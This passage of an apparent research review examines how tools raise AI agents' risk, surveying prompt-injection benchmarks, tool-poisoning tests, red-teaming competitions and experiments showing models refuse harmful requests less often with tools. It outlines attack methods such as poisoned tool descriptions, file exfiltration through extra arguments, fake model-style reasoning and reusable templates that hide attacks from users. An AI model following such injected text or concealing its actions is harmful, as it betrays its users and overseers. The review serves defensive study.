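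The trifecta describes data theft, so an agent missing one of the three parts isn't necessarily safe. An attacker who wants to delete a file or trigger a payment needs only a way to get text to the model and a tool that can do it.

### Could models learn the difference?

The most doubtful premise is that models can't reliably separate instructions from data. This is true of current models, but better ones might be able to. Developers already train models to prioritize the user's instructions, and they mark outside text to set it apart. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the separation into the model's architecture. If such methods worked well enough, the assistant would treat the stranger's paragraph as information to report to the bookkeeper, not as instructions to follow.

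Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data by placing an unrelated instruction in the part of the input meant for commands, then in the part meant for data. The model should carry out the instruction in the first case and ignore it in the second. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), which introduced this kind of measurement, tested nine models and found that none kept the two apart reliably. Neither rewording the prompts nor training the models further solved the problem without making the models less useful. Those models are now old, so the result may not apply to current ones.

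A reply from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doesn't depend on any one generation of models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters a database command in a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the contents of the form as a command. A language model offers no such guarantee because it processes all its input the same way, by predicting the next piece of text. Training the model to separate instructions from data, and marking which text is data, make an attack less likely to work, but the model still has no built-in distinction between the two. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and advises designers to ask what an attacker could do with direct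 access to the model's tools.

This is a good reason not to expect a complete solution, but it doesn't mean that attacks must succeed often. A low success rate can still be dangerous if attackers can keep trying. If one hostile email in 1,000 worked and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 1,000 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But fraudulent invoices also fool people, and an assistant that accepted one in 1,000 might make that mistake less often than some bookkeepers. The risk depends on how often attacks succeed, which researchers measure in experiments, and on what the tools allow a successful attacker to do.

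Agents also share more weaknesses with each other than bookkeepers do. An email that fools one copy of a model has a good chance of fooling the others. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, warns that an attacker can repeat one successful method against many applications because the protocol standardizes how models use tools.

### Errors over many steps

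A chat-only system makes mistakes too, but a person normally sees each answer before anyone acts on it. An agent may take many steps before anyone checks them. More steps mean more chances for a mistake, and an early mistake can spoil all the later work.

The usual calculation assumes that a task has *n* steps, that the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never corrects itself. The probability that the agent completes the whole task correctly is then *pⁿ*. An agent with 99% accuracy on each step would complete a 100-step task correctly about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

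The formula also gives the longest task that an agent can complete with a chosen chance of success, *s*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps and get ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 50% chance of success, this gives the last column below:

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
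|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

People often use this arithmetic to argue that agents can't be trusted with long tasks. Sinha and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from it. A seemingly small gain in accuracy, from 99% to 99.9%, lets an agent handle tasks ten times as long.

Steps are hard to count in real work, where "fix the billing page" could be 5 steps or 50. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a person would need to do it. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

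### When the calculation fails

Both assumptions are doubtful. Agents can notice and repair their mistakes, which makes the formula too pessimistic. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs 90% of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave an error, and its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%.

An agent's ability to fix its mistakes depends on feedback. Researchers at METR, an organization that tests AI models, read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them, but still struggled when they had no clear sign of whether an action had worked. An agent writing code gets plenty of feedback because programs crash and tests fail, but one that emails a supplier the wrong payment date gets none until the supplier complains.

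Errors also cluster, so the steps aren't independent. Suppose an agent working on 100-step tasks misunderstands one request in ten, makes ten errors on each of those tasks, and makes none on the rest. It averages one error per 100 steps, but 90% of its tasks are free of errors, compared with the formula's 37%. But one error can also lead to more. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained their own mistakes, although models that reason at length before answering didn't show this effect.

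Failures can also cluster across agents. Stein points out that many agents run on the same few models, so a single faulty update could cause failures in many organizations at once. A hundred firms hit on the same morning may all have to wait for the same engineers, who could have helped each firm if the failures had come a day apart.

Researchers still disagree about whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) and now thinks the rate of failure probably falls. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the usual evidence, a curve of success against task length, can't establish that the rate falls, because some tasks are harder than others.

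Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half a 10% risk. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed and most of the remaining ones are easy, so the average risk at the next step is only about 2.2%. The risk per step hasn't changed for any task, but the falling average makes agents look more reliable as they go.

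Zhao proposes running each task more than once. If the failure rate is constant within a task, two attempts at a 30-minute task should both succeed about as often as one attempt at a 60-minute task. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. Some results suggested a rising rate, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

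The formula is still a reasonable first guess. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes for the decline in success, and the shape predicted by *pⁿ* fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the decline followed a threshold pattern, in which strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed.

### Failing a task and causing damage

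Even an accurate formula for success wouldn't measure harm. If the bookkeeper's assistant can't find invoice HP-2047 and says so, it has failed, but she has lost only a few minutes. If it reads the wrong row, promises Harrow Paper the wrong payment date and reports that everything is done, it has caused damage, but an automatic test that checked only whether a reply had gone out would count this as a success. An agent can also delete something important while doing exactly what the user asked.

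The damage depends on how often an agent takes a wrong action, how often somebody catches it in time and how hard it is to undo. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, and its task has 99 steps that it can redo and a final email that it can't unsend. If the agent repairs all its earlier mistakes, the chance of sending a bad email is about 1%. If it repairs none and every mistake carries through to the email, the chance is about 63%. This calculation doesn't show where a real agent would fall between these figures.

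The error argument therefore holds in a narrower form than *pⁿ* implies. Tools add risk when a wrong action takes effect before anyone has checked it and nobody can easily reverse it. The chance of this may be low for each task, and repair can lower it further, but even an agent that is good at recovering from mistakes cannot take back an email it has sent.

Errors can also cause the kind of harm that people associate with attackers. Gaire and colleagues give the example of a model that gets a tool's parameters wrong and writes private data to a public log.

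### Misuse: from advice to execution

Harmful projects require knowledge, skill and labour. A chat-only system can supply knowledge, but the user still has to do the work. An agent can also do some of the work, which would probably let more people complete such projects and let each of them do more.

Someone who wants to defraud small businesses might get a convincing letter from a chat-only system, but would still have to find the businesses, send the letters, answer the replies and keep track of who had paid. An agent with a browser, a mail tool and a database could do much of this. It can also read the error when something doesn't work and try again, whereas a person using a chat-only system has to understand the problem well enough to describe it.

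Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users sometimes get around this with a "jailbreak", a prompt that makes a model break its safety rules. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that a jailbreak of a chatbot without tools produces forbidden text, but the same jailbreak of an agent connected to tools can become a command to send or execute something. A failure to refuse could therefore do more harm when the model has tools.

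A sceptic can answer that the capable offenders who do the most harm automated their work long ago. They already have software that sends bulk email and scripts that search computers for weaknesses, so an agent adds little. People who can't use those tools may not be able to direct an agent through a complicated crime either. If both points are right, letting models act would not greatly increase the harm that either group can do.

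But a script can only handle situations its author foresaw. If a victim asks an awkward question or a website changes its login page, a person has to step in. An agent can often respond by itself. Stein makes a similar comparison about legitimate trading, where agents can adapt a strategy in ways that older software couldn't, and at a lower cost than a human trader. Greshake and colleagues found that an attacker could leave much of the planning to the model. They told Bing Chat to persuade a user without raising suspicion, and it chose its own topics and tactics.

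This only partly answers the sceptic. An experienced criminal group may mostly just do more of what it already does, and a complete beginner may not recognize when the agent has gone wrong. People between them, who know what they want to do and roughly how but lack the time or a particular skill, could gain the most. Agents are also limited to work that software can reach. A company that runs a model for its customers can watch for suspicious tool calls and close accounts, but it can't do this when an offender runs a model on his own machine.

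### Reasons to expect less extra risk

One counter-argument that applies to manipulation, error and misuse alike is that chat-only systems already affect the world through their users, who can believe a false claim or paste faulty code into a company's website. Stein accepts that a model with no action tools can still deceive people. If the bookkeeper copies every draft into her mail program without reading it, this is little safer than letting an agent send the drafts itself.

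So the risk from tools is only the difference between what an agent does and what people would have done with the same model's advice. That difference may be small for a user who trusts every answer. It should be larger when a careful person would have caught a mistake, or when there is too much output for anyone to copy by hand. An agent could repeat a mistake in 300 customer records, whereas a person might notice it after pasting in one bad answer.

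Tools can make a model's mistakes worse, but they can also make mistakes less frequent. The bookkeeper's assistant can use `find_invoices` to look up the payment date, whereas without access to the accounts it would have to ask her or guess.

However, most of this benefit comes from tools that only read, while tools that act cause most of the direct damage. The printing firm's assistant, for instance, can read the accounts but can't release payments. Reading is still a risk, because the searches that help the model check facts can also expose it to hostile text. The firm's own accounts are a safer source than the open web, but they may still include text from outsiders, such as an invoice description written by a supplier.

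The last counter-argument is that a shared protocol makes agents easier to supervise, because the host can record every call and stop some of them. A government can also anticipate some uses of agents by watching the public registries of tools that developers publish. Stein points to an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar that appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own assistants.

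These are advantages over a collection of private connectors, but a central checkpoint has limits. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put it. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass. One close to the database or bank account is harder to bypass but may receive only a valid credential and a request. Checking calls one at a time can also miss what they reveal together. An assistant that reads someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may be able to infer a relationship that no single source discloses.

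The checkpoint also protects only those applications whose developers use it. An attacker with a method that works across applications doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

### What the arguments predict

All three arguments are about the difference tools make, so the best test compares an agent with a person using a chat-only version of the same model.

To test the argument about manipulation, researchers can give both systems the same hostile text and record whether the model follows it and whether the attacker gains anything. The model might follow the text equally often in both, but the attacker should gain more from the agent. Removing one part of the lethal trifecta should sharply reduce data theft, even if the model follows hostile instructions as often as before. The argument would be weaker if models kept ignoring such text when attackers could try many times and adapt after each failure.

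If the error argument is right, success should fall as tasks get longer, which researchers can test by running the same tasks repeatedly. To measure damage, they also have to count the wrong actions that took effect and check how hard they would be to reverse. Damage should depend much more on the number of irreversible actions than on the total number of steps. An agent that could undo everything it did might fail just as many tasks but should cause far less lasting damage.

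For misuse, the simplest test is to make the same harmful request with and without tools, then compare how often the model refuses and how much of the work gets done. But this doesn't show whether an offender needed the help. To find out, researchers would have to compare beginners and experts who use an agent, a chat-only system or ordinary software. If the sceptics are right, experts will do about as well with the software they already have as with an agent, and beginners will get little further with an agent than with a chat-only system.

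## Experiments on manipulation through hostile text

Researchers test whether hostile text can manipulate agents by attacking them in simulated workplaces, where a successful attack harms nobody. In the largest of these tests, some attacks succeeded against every model. Reported success rates range from 0.5% to more than 70%, and much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers built the tests and counted attempts.

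### How a test works

A test needs a simulated workplace, an ordinary task from a user, a hostile instruction somewhere in the material the agent will read, and a check on whether the attack succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. One email concerns a contract deadline. Another looks like marketing, and the attacker controls part of its text. The attacker wants the assistant to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

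To score an attack, a program first checks whether the assistant made the harmful tool call. A language model then grades how well the assistant's reply hides what happened. In most scenarios, an attack must pass both checks to count as a success. Other researchers count the harmful action alone, which gives a higher success rate for the same behaviour.

The measured success rate of attacks also depends on how runs are judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks, attacks compromised 19.6% of runs according to a language model judge and 15.4% according to fixed rules.

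Many current tests follow the pattern of AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. An earlier benchmark, InjecAgent, gave the model a single turn with a tool result that contained hostile text. AgentDojo also puts hostile text in tool results, but it adds a simulated environment that keeps its state over several turns, so an agent's action can change what it finds later.

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date, however. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who could adapt have broken defences that had reported a 0% attack success rate. A new model can also do well on an old benchmark because its developer trained it against known attacks. Adaptive tests are harder to repeat on new models because, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), most researchers withhold their attack programs for fear of misuse.

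### Poisoned tool descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested tool poisoning with 1,348 cases built around 353 tools from 45 live MCP servers. In each case, the researchers added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine list, gave the model a harmless request and recorded the tool calls it wrote.

An attack succeeded only if the model used one of the legitimate tools to do the harm. The poisoned tool never had to run, because its description was enough. Wang and colleagues used three kinds of attack:

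| What the poisoned description does | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitates a tool the user asks for, and adds an unrelated harmful step | 36.7% |
| Poses as a background rule that requires an extra step before ordinary work | 26.7% |
| Changes an argument in a call that the user wanted anyway | 46.7% |

An attack of the last kind would be bad for the printing firm. The bookkeeper asks her assistant to email Harrow Paper, and the draft the model puts on her screen is correct except for the recipient's address.

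The average success rate was 36.5% across 20 configurations of 16 models. Wang and colleagues ran four of the models, all versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Results ranged from 5.1% for one of the Qwen3 models without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. All of these models are now old, and the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers included.

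Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate in the paper, at less than 3%, but attacks on it worked only 34.3% of the time. Most failed attacks failed because the model did what the user had asked and ignored the rest. *INFUSE* found the same pattern in 2026, with no model refusing more than 1.0% of the time.

A silent failure protects the user once but gives her no reason to remove the poisoned tool, which is still there for her next request. In 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool directly. Wang and colleagues counted this as a failure because it is less stealthy, but a real attacker might still benefit from having the agent run his tool.

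The attacks in MCPTox could not adapt, and one result suggests that adapting could make a large difference to their success. Wang and colleagues reran their tests with two stock phrases that attackers use to make an instruction seem more important. On average, the phrases raised the success rate by only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points. But with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one phrase cut the success rate of argument-changing attacks from 47.7% to 6.4%, while the other raised it to 53.7%. An attacker who could see those results would use only the second phrase.

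MCPTox also scores only the tool call the model writes. In many cases the attacker wanted the model to read a private key, but would still need a way to get the key out.

### Seven applications, four attacks

People use models through applications, which may add their own warnings, approval screens and limits. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard tested seven such applications for *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), which calls them "MCP clients", although the protocol's term is "hosts". The researchers connected each application to a malicious server on their own machine, made a harmless request such as adding two numbers, and observed what happened.

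The server's poisoned tools tried to collect private files, keep a secret log of the user's other tool calls, show a link with a hidden destination, and get the application to download and run a script. The team's longer journal article, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), gives these outcomes:

| Application | Private files | Secret log | Deceptive link | Remote script |
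|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partial | Blocked, with a warning | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cline | Blocked, with a warning | Blocked | Blocked, with a warning | Complied |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Cursor | Complied | Complied | Complied | Complied |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |

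Cursor, a code editor, had the worst results. While the user saw a request to add two numbers, the model read two private files and passed their contents to the poisoned tool in an extra argument. Cursor asked for approval but didn't mention any danger. Cline, an extension for another editor, recognized the same attack, told the user about it and refused to read the files.

Some of the other entries in the table need qualifying. Claude Code and Gemini CLI blocked the deceptive link only because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers found such links could not appear. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script only after being explicitly told to, and both rejected obviously suspicious addresses. This is weaker evidence of manipulation than running a script nobody had mentioned would be. The journal article also reports a 0% attack success rate for Claude Desktop, although the article's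 results mark the logging attack as partly successful.

The article argues that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the applications didn't all run the same model. Cursor used several models under its default setting, Gemini CLI used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow used an older Claude model. The fairest comparison is between Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue, which all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Desktop and Continue blocked the theft of private files, but Claude Code only partly blocked it. So the application makes some difference, but one reported outcome for each combination isn't enough to show how much.

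Five of the seven applications in the test did not check a tool's description before passing it to the model. The test also revealed a problem with human approval. Claude Desktop and Cline showed the user every argument before a call, but a long argument ran off the side of the window, so a user who clicked "Approve" without scrolling could miss the stolen text at the end.

### Two public competitions

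In the largest tests, people attacked agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, for prizes worth $171,800. The scenarios imitated deployed agents, such as a medical assistant with access to patients' records, but the tools were simulated. Participants saw the results immediately and could change their attacks. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, including at least once against every model.

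Many of these attempts were direct attacks, in which the participant talked to the agent as its user, for example to get a shopping assistant to sell a gun to a 14-year-old. In indirect attacks, the participant hid instructions in data that the agent would read. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. When the goal was a forbidden action, indirect attacks succeeded in 36.8% and direct ones in 4.2%. Participants chose their own methods, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the results fit the argument that agents are especially vulnerable to text from outside.

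Dziemian and colleagues describe a follow-up that Gray Swan held in late 2025. It allowed only indirect attacks, and the agent's reply usually had to hide the attack from the user. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants could again see which attacks worked and adapt. The attack success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%.

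The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, advised on the competition's scoring and received the full data. Staff from both co-wrote the paper.

Participants mostly succeeded with tricks similar to those con artists use. They wrote fake reasoning in the model's style that treated the decision to comply as already made. They also instructed it to suppress doubts, promised rewards or threatened penalties. The most effective trick succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, only slightly above the 3.2% rate for all attempts.

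Attacks could also be reused, which was more worrying. One participant wrote a template that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes of wording, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, whereas attacks that had worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. These results support the warning by Gaire and colleagues that an attacker can reuse one successful method against many applications.

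According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI developer Reflection published in November, Gray Swan ran the competition again in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, with scenarios that include data theft, data destruction and unintended payments.

### Why one success rate misleads

These experiments differ in almost everything that affects the result:

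| Experiment | Attempts | Could attackers adapt? | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,348 test cases, 20 configurations | No | 36.5% on average |
| Huang and colleagues | 28 combinations of application and attack | No | 5 complied, 7 partial |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | About 1.8 million | Yes | 27.1% of sessions with indirect attacks |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 271,588 | Yes | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, by model |

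The lower rate in the last row does not show that attackers do worse when they can adapt, because the models are newer than those in the first row and the rate counts every half-formed idea that a participant tried. Participants could test an attack as often as they liked and then submit the promising versions for judging. The same 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The 2025 competition has a similar gap, with successes in about 3.4% of attempts but 12.7% of sessions.

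Requiring the attack to stay hidden also lowers the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in only about half of those. An attacker who wanted to delete a database might not care whether the user found out afterward.

Even a perfectly measured rate per attempt would say little about an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

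| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can send 100 emails is more likely than not to succeed at least once. Developers who cut the rate from 8.5% to 0.5% have made attacks much harder, but they haven't stopped someone who can try 1,000 times for free.

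Real attempts aren't independent, however, as the competition data show. Participants attacked Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000 times in 37 scored scenarios, or about 324 times per scenario if the attempts were spread evenly. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have failed in about seven scenarios, but they failed in 24. Some goals were evidently much harder to reach than others, or attracted much less effort. The formula therefore probably overstates the risk to well-protected tasks and understates it for weak ones.

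The average also includes clumsy attempts, while a serious attacker would use only the best ones. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Participants needed about 200 attempts on average to find an attack that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but someone who already has one faces much better odds than 1 in 200.

After its 2025 competition, Gray Swan collected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that weren't in the competition. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with a single attack per scenario, and most broke them in nearly all scenarios with ten.

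### Are more capable models easier to manipulate?

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more susceptible to tool poisoning because they are better at following instructions, including hostile ones. They note that the AgentDojo researchers had observed something similar. If this were generally true, risk would grow with every new model.

Their own results for Qwen3 support it only in part. The four models appear here from smallest to largest:

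| Model | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14b | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32b | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235b | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made all of these models more vulnerable, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Model size had no consistent effect. The 14b model did better than the smaller 8b model, and the largest model did better than the 32b model.

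The effect of reasoning also varies by model. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they worked 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. In the 2025 competition, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini.

Newer evidence mostly weighs against the claim that more capable models are easier to manipulate. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success across the 13 models in the later competition with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models were slightly harder to manipulate, but the result wasn't statistically significant. With so few models, a 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.74 to +0.29, so greater capability could make models much harder to manipulate or modestly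 easier.

Among models from the same developer, the more capable ones tended to be safer. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Of the attacks collected in the competition, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which came out too late to be included, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison slightly favors Gemini 3 Pro, since participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But no more than 369 of the 2,679 attacks were developed against any one model, too few to explain the whole difference.

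*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports a larger gap between older and newer models. It tested hostile text in documents that models use to write compliance paperwork. The attacks succeeded between 84% and 90% of the time against three small open models, 55.8% of the time against GPT-4o and 10.7% of the time against the much newer Claude Sonnet 5. The five models differ in age, size and developer, so capability may not explain the gap. Claude Sonnet 5's resistance also varied by type of attack. Attempts to override its instructions, break the format, leak data or suppress information succeeded at most 5% of the time, so other kinds of attack must have raised its average.

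Small models did worst on that test, but several old or small ones looked fairly safe in MCPTox, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, with an attack success rate of 14.9%. This may be because a weak model can easily write a false sentence but may fail to carry out an attack that requires the right tool with the right arguments. If so, some of its apparent safety comes from incompetence and would disappear as the model improved, unless the developer also trained it to resist.

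The developer's training seems to matter more than the model's capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also found that GPT-4.5 was not much more robust than GPT-4o, despite being far larger. A company can't assume that switching to a better model will by itself make its agent safer or more dangerous.

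### What the simulations leave out

Participants in the later competition had several advantages over a real attacker. They could read the whole conversation up to the hostile text, and they knew which tool call they had to trigger. The stranger who writes to the printing firm would have to guess or find out that the bookkeeper's assistant has a tool called `find_invoices`, and when she will next ask it to search her inbox. Gray Swan also asked companies to turn off the filters that normally screen a model's input and output, and it ran most of the models without reasoning.

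For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That description is too strong if it refers to the success rates. Participants of mixed skill, competing for a share of $40,000, won't have found every attack that a well-funded group could find. They also had only one turn, but a real attacker can send a second email after seeing how the agent answered the first.

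Failure has almost no consequences for an attacker in a competition, but in real life it may expose him. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of being noticed, after which the firm blocks the attacker for good. His chance of ever succeeding is only about 17%, however many emails he sends. Without the risk of detection, it would exceed 63% after 100 attempts. But he can avoid much of this risk by buying the same assistant, practising on his own account and attacking the firm only once he has a method that works.

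The other large gap between the experiments and real use is in permissions. Scenario designers give the agent a tool that can do the harm, and usually nobody has to approve the call. A real agent may lack the tool, or the host may hold the call for a person to check. The printing firm's assistant, for example, can't release a payment no matter how thoroughly a stranger manipulates it. The success rates therefore measure how often attacks work on agents that already have the necessary permissions, and the experiments can't show how common such agents are.

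The simulated material may affect the results. In the later competition, attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for agents using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, while a language model generated some of the other tools' output. The researchers suspect that the models resisted attacks better when the material resembled their safety training. If that is right, artificial scenarios may exaggerate the risk.

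MCPTox and the two competitions also didn't give the same hostile text to a chat-only version of each model, so they don't isolate the effect of tools. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* comes closest to that comparison. Its models only had to produce documents, and they still followed hostile instructions, so a model doesn't need tools to be manipulated.

Some of these gaps may narrow. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week bug bounty in which participants attack production agents, including the software that companies ship around their models. Reflection, one of the sponsors, calls it the most realistic challenge of its kind so far, although participants have permission to attack and so, unlike real attackers, don't need to avoid being caught.

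## Experiments on misuse: the same request with and without tools

A model that fails to refuse a harmful request can do more damage when it has tools, and researchers have found that tools may also make it less likely to refuse. They give a model a harmful request in an ordinary chat, repeat the request with tools attached, and compare how often the model refuses. In the three experiments that report both rates, every model refused less often with tools, by between 2 and 84 percentage points.

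### Harmful questions about pictures

The broadest comparison, *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models that read both images and text. It used nearly 8,000 pairs of a picture and a harmful question from three public benchmarks, such as a picture of a pickpocket with the question "How can I do this?" Each model answered the questions once without tools and once with four tools, which let it zoom in, label objects, read text in the picture and run code on the image. A language model judged the answers, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 97 of 100 samples.

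On average, the models failed to refuse 32.3% of requests without tools and 38.0% with them. That is a rise of 5.7 points, or 17.7% of the original rate. The rate rose for every model on every benchmark, though by very different amounts:

| Model | Failed to refuse without tools | Failed to refuse with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
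| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |

On one benchmark of 2,241 requests, having tools made Claude Opus 4.7 less likely to refuse overall, but more likely to refuse some requests. It refused 252 requests only when it had no tools and 107 only when it had them.

For some models, these request-by-request counts don't match the rates in the paper's main results. For Qwen3-VL on the same benchmark, the counts imply a rise of about 4.5 points, but the main results give 16. Recalculating all the rises from the counts gives an average of about 5 points instead of 5.7, so there is still a rise, but its exact size is uncertain.

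The tools could only inspect a picture, so the harmful output was a written answer both with and without them. The experiment shows that tools can make a model less likely to refuse even when they give it no new way to act.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

A zoom tool might crop out the part of a picture that shows something is wrong. To test whether this affects refusals, Takehi and colleagues gave the models only a zoom tool, then replaced it with a dummy that always returned the original picture. The models failed to refuse 34.0% of requests with the real tool and 34.2% with the dummy, so what the tool returned made almost no difference.

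The instructions that came with the tools could also have caused the rise in failures. In the main experiment, the researchers told models to work through a loop of looking, researching and reviewing. When they cut these instructions to two short sentences for five commercial models, tools still raised failures by 3.8 points, compared with 4.2 under the full instructions.

The effect also appeared with tools the researchers hadn't built. A version of Gemini 3 Flash with Google's built-in tools for examining images failed to refuse 48.2% of requests, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version. The researchers couldn't control those tools, so other differences between the two versions may have contributed.

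### Two proposed causes

Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool outputs bury the harmful request as they pile up after it, an effect they call "context dilution". For requests that a model had refused without tools, they counted the calls it made when it had tools. The failure rate was close to zero with no calls and rose with one, two, and three or more.

This fits the explanation, but it would also happen if the calls had no effect. A model that refuses immediately has no reason to call a tool, while a model that has started on an answer may call several. The number of calls could therefore result from the decision to help rather than cause it.

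A better test was to repeat the original question and picture just before the final answer, without mentioning safety. This reduced failures by 7.6% on average. The paper doesn't specify whether the reduction is relative, but it probably is, because 7.6 percentage points would be more than the whole increase that tools caused. A relative reduction would be about 3 points, roughly half of that increase. However, the researchers also turned the tools off for the final answer, which may have contributed to the improvement.

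Their other proposed cause is "safety focus displacement", in which the model concentrates on reporting what its tools found instead of considering whether it should help. To test this, they compared how answers began when a model refused the same request both with and without tools. Without tools, 81% of these answers opened with a refusal or a safety concern. With tools, only 48% did, and most of the rest opened by describing the picture. Tools clearly changed how the models wrote, but all these answers ended in refusal, so they can't show that the change caused any of the failures.

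### Seeing a tool and being told to use it

Questions about pictures are a weak test of misuse, because someone misusing an agent wants it to act. For requests that call for action, many researchers use AgentHarm, a benchmark that Andriushchenko and colleagues released in 2024. It contains harmful tasks in 11 categories, the simulated tools needed to carry them out, and a harmless counterpart for each task.

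Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, used AgentHarm to separate the effect of seeing a tool from that of being told to use it. They tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, under five conditions. The request stayed the same, but the surrounding instructions and tools changed. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused:

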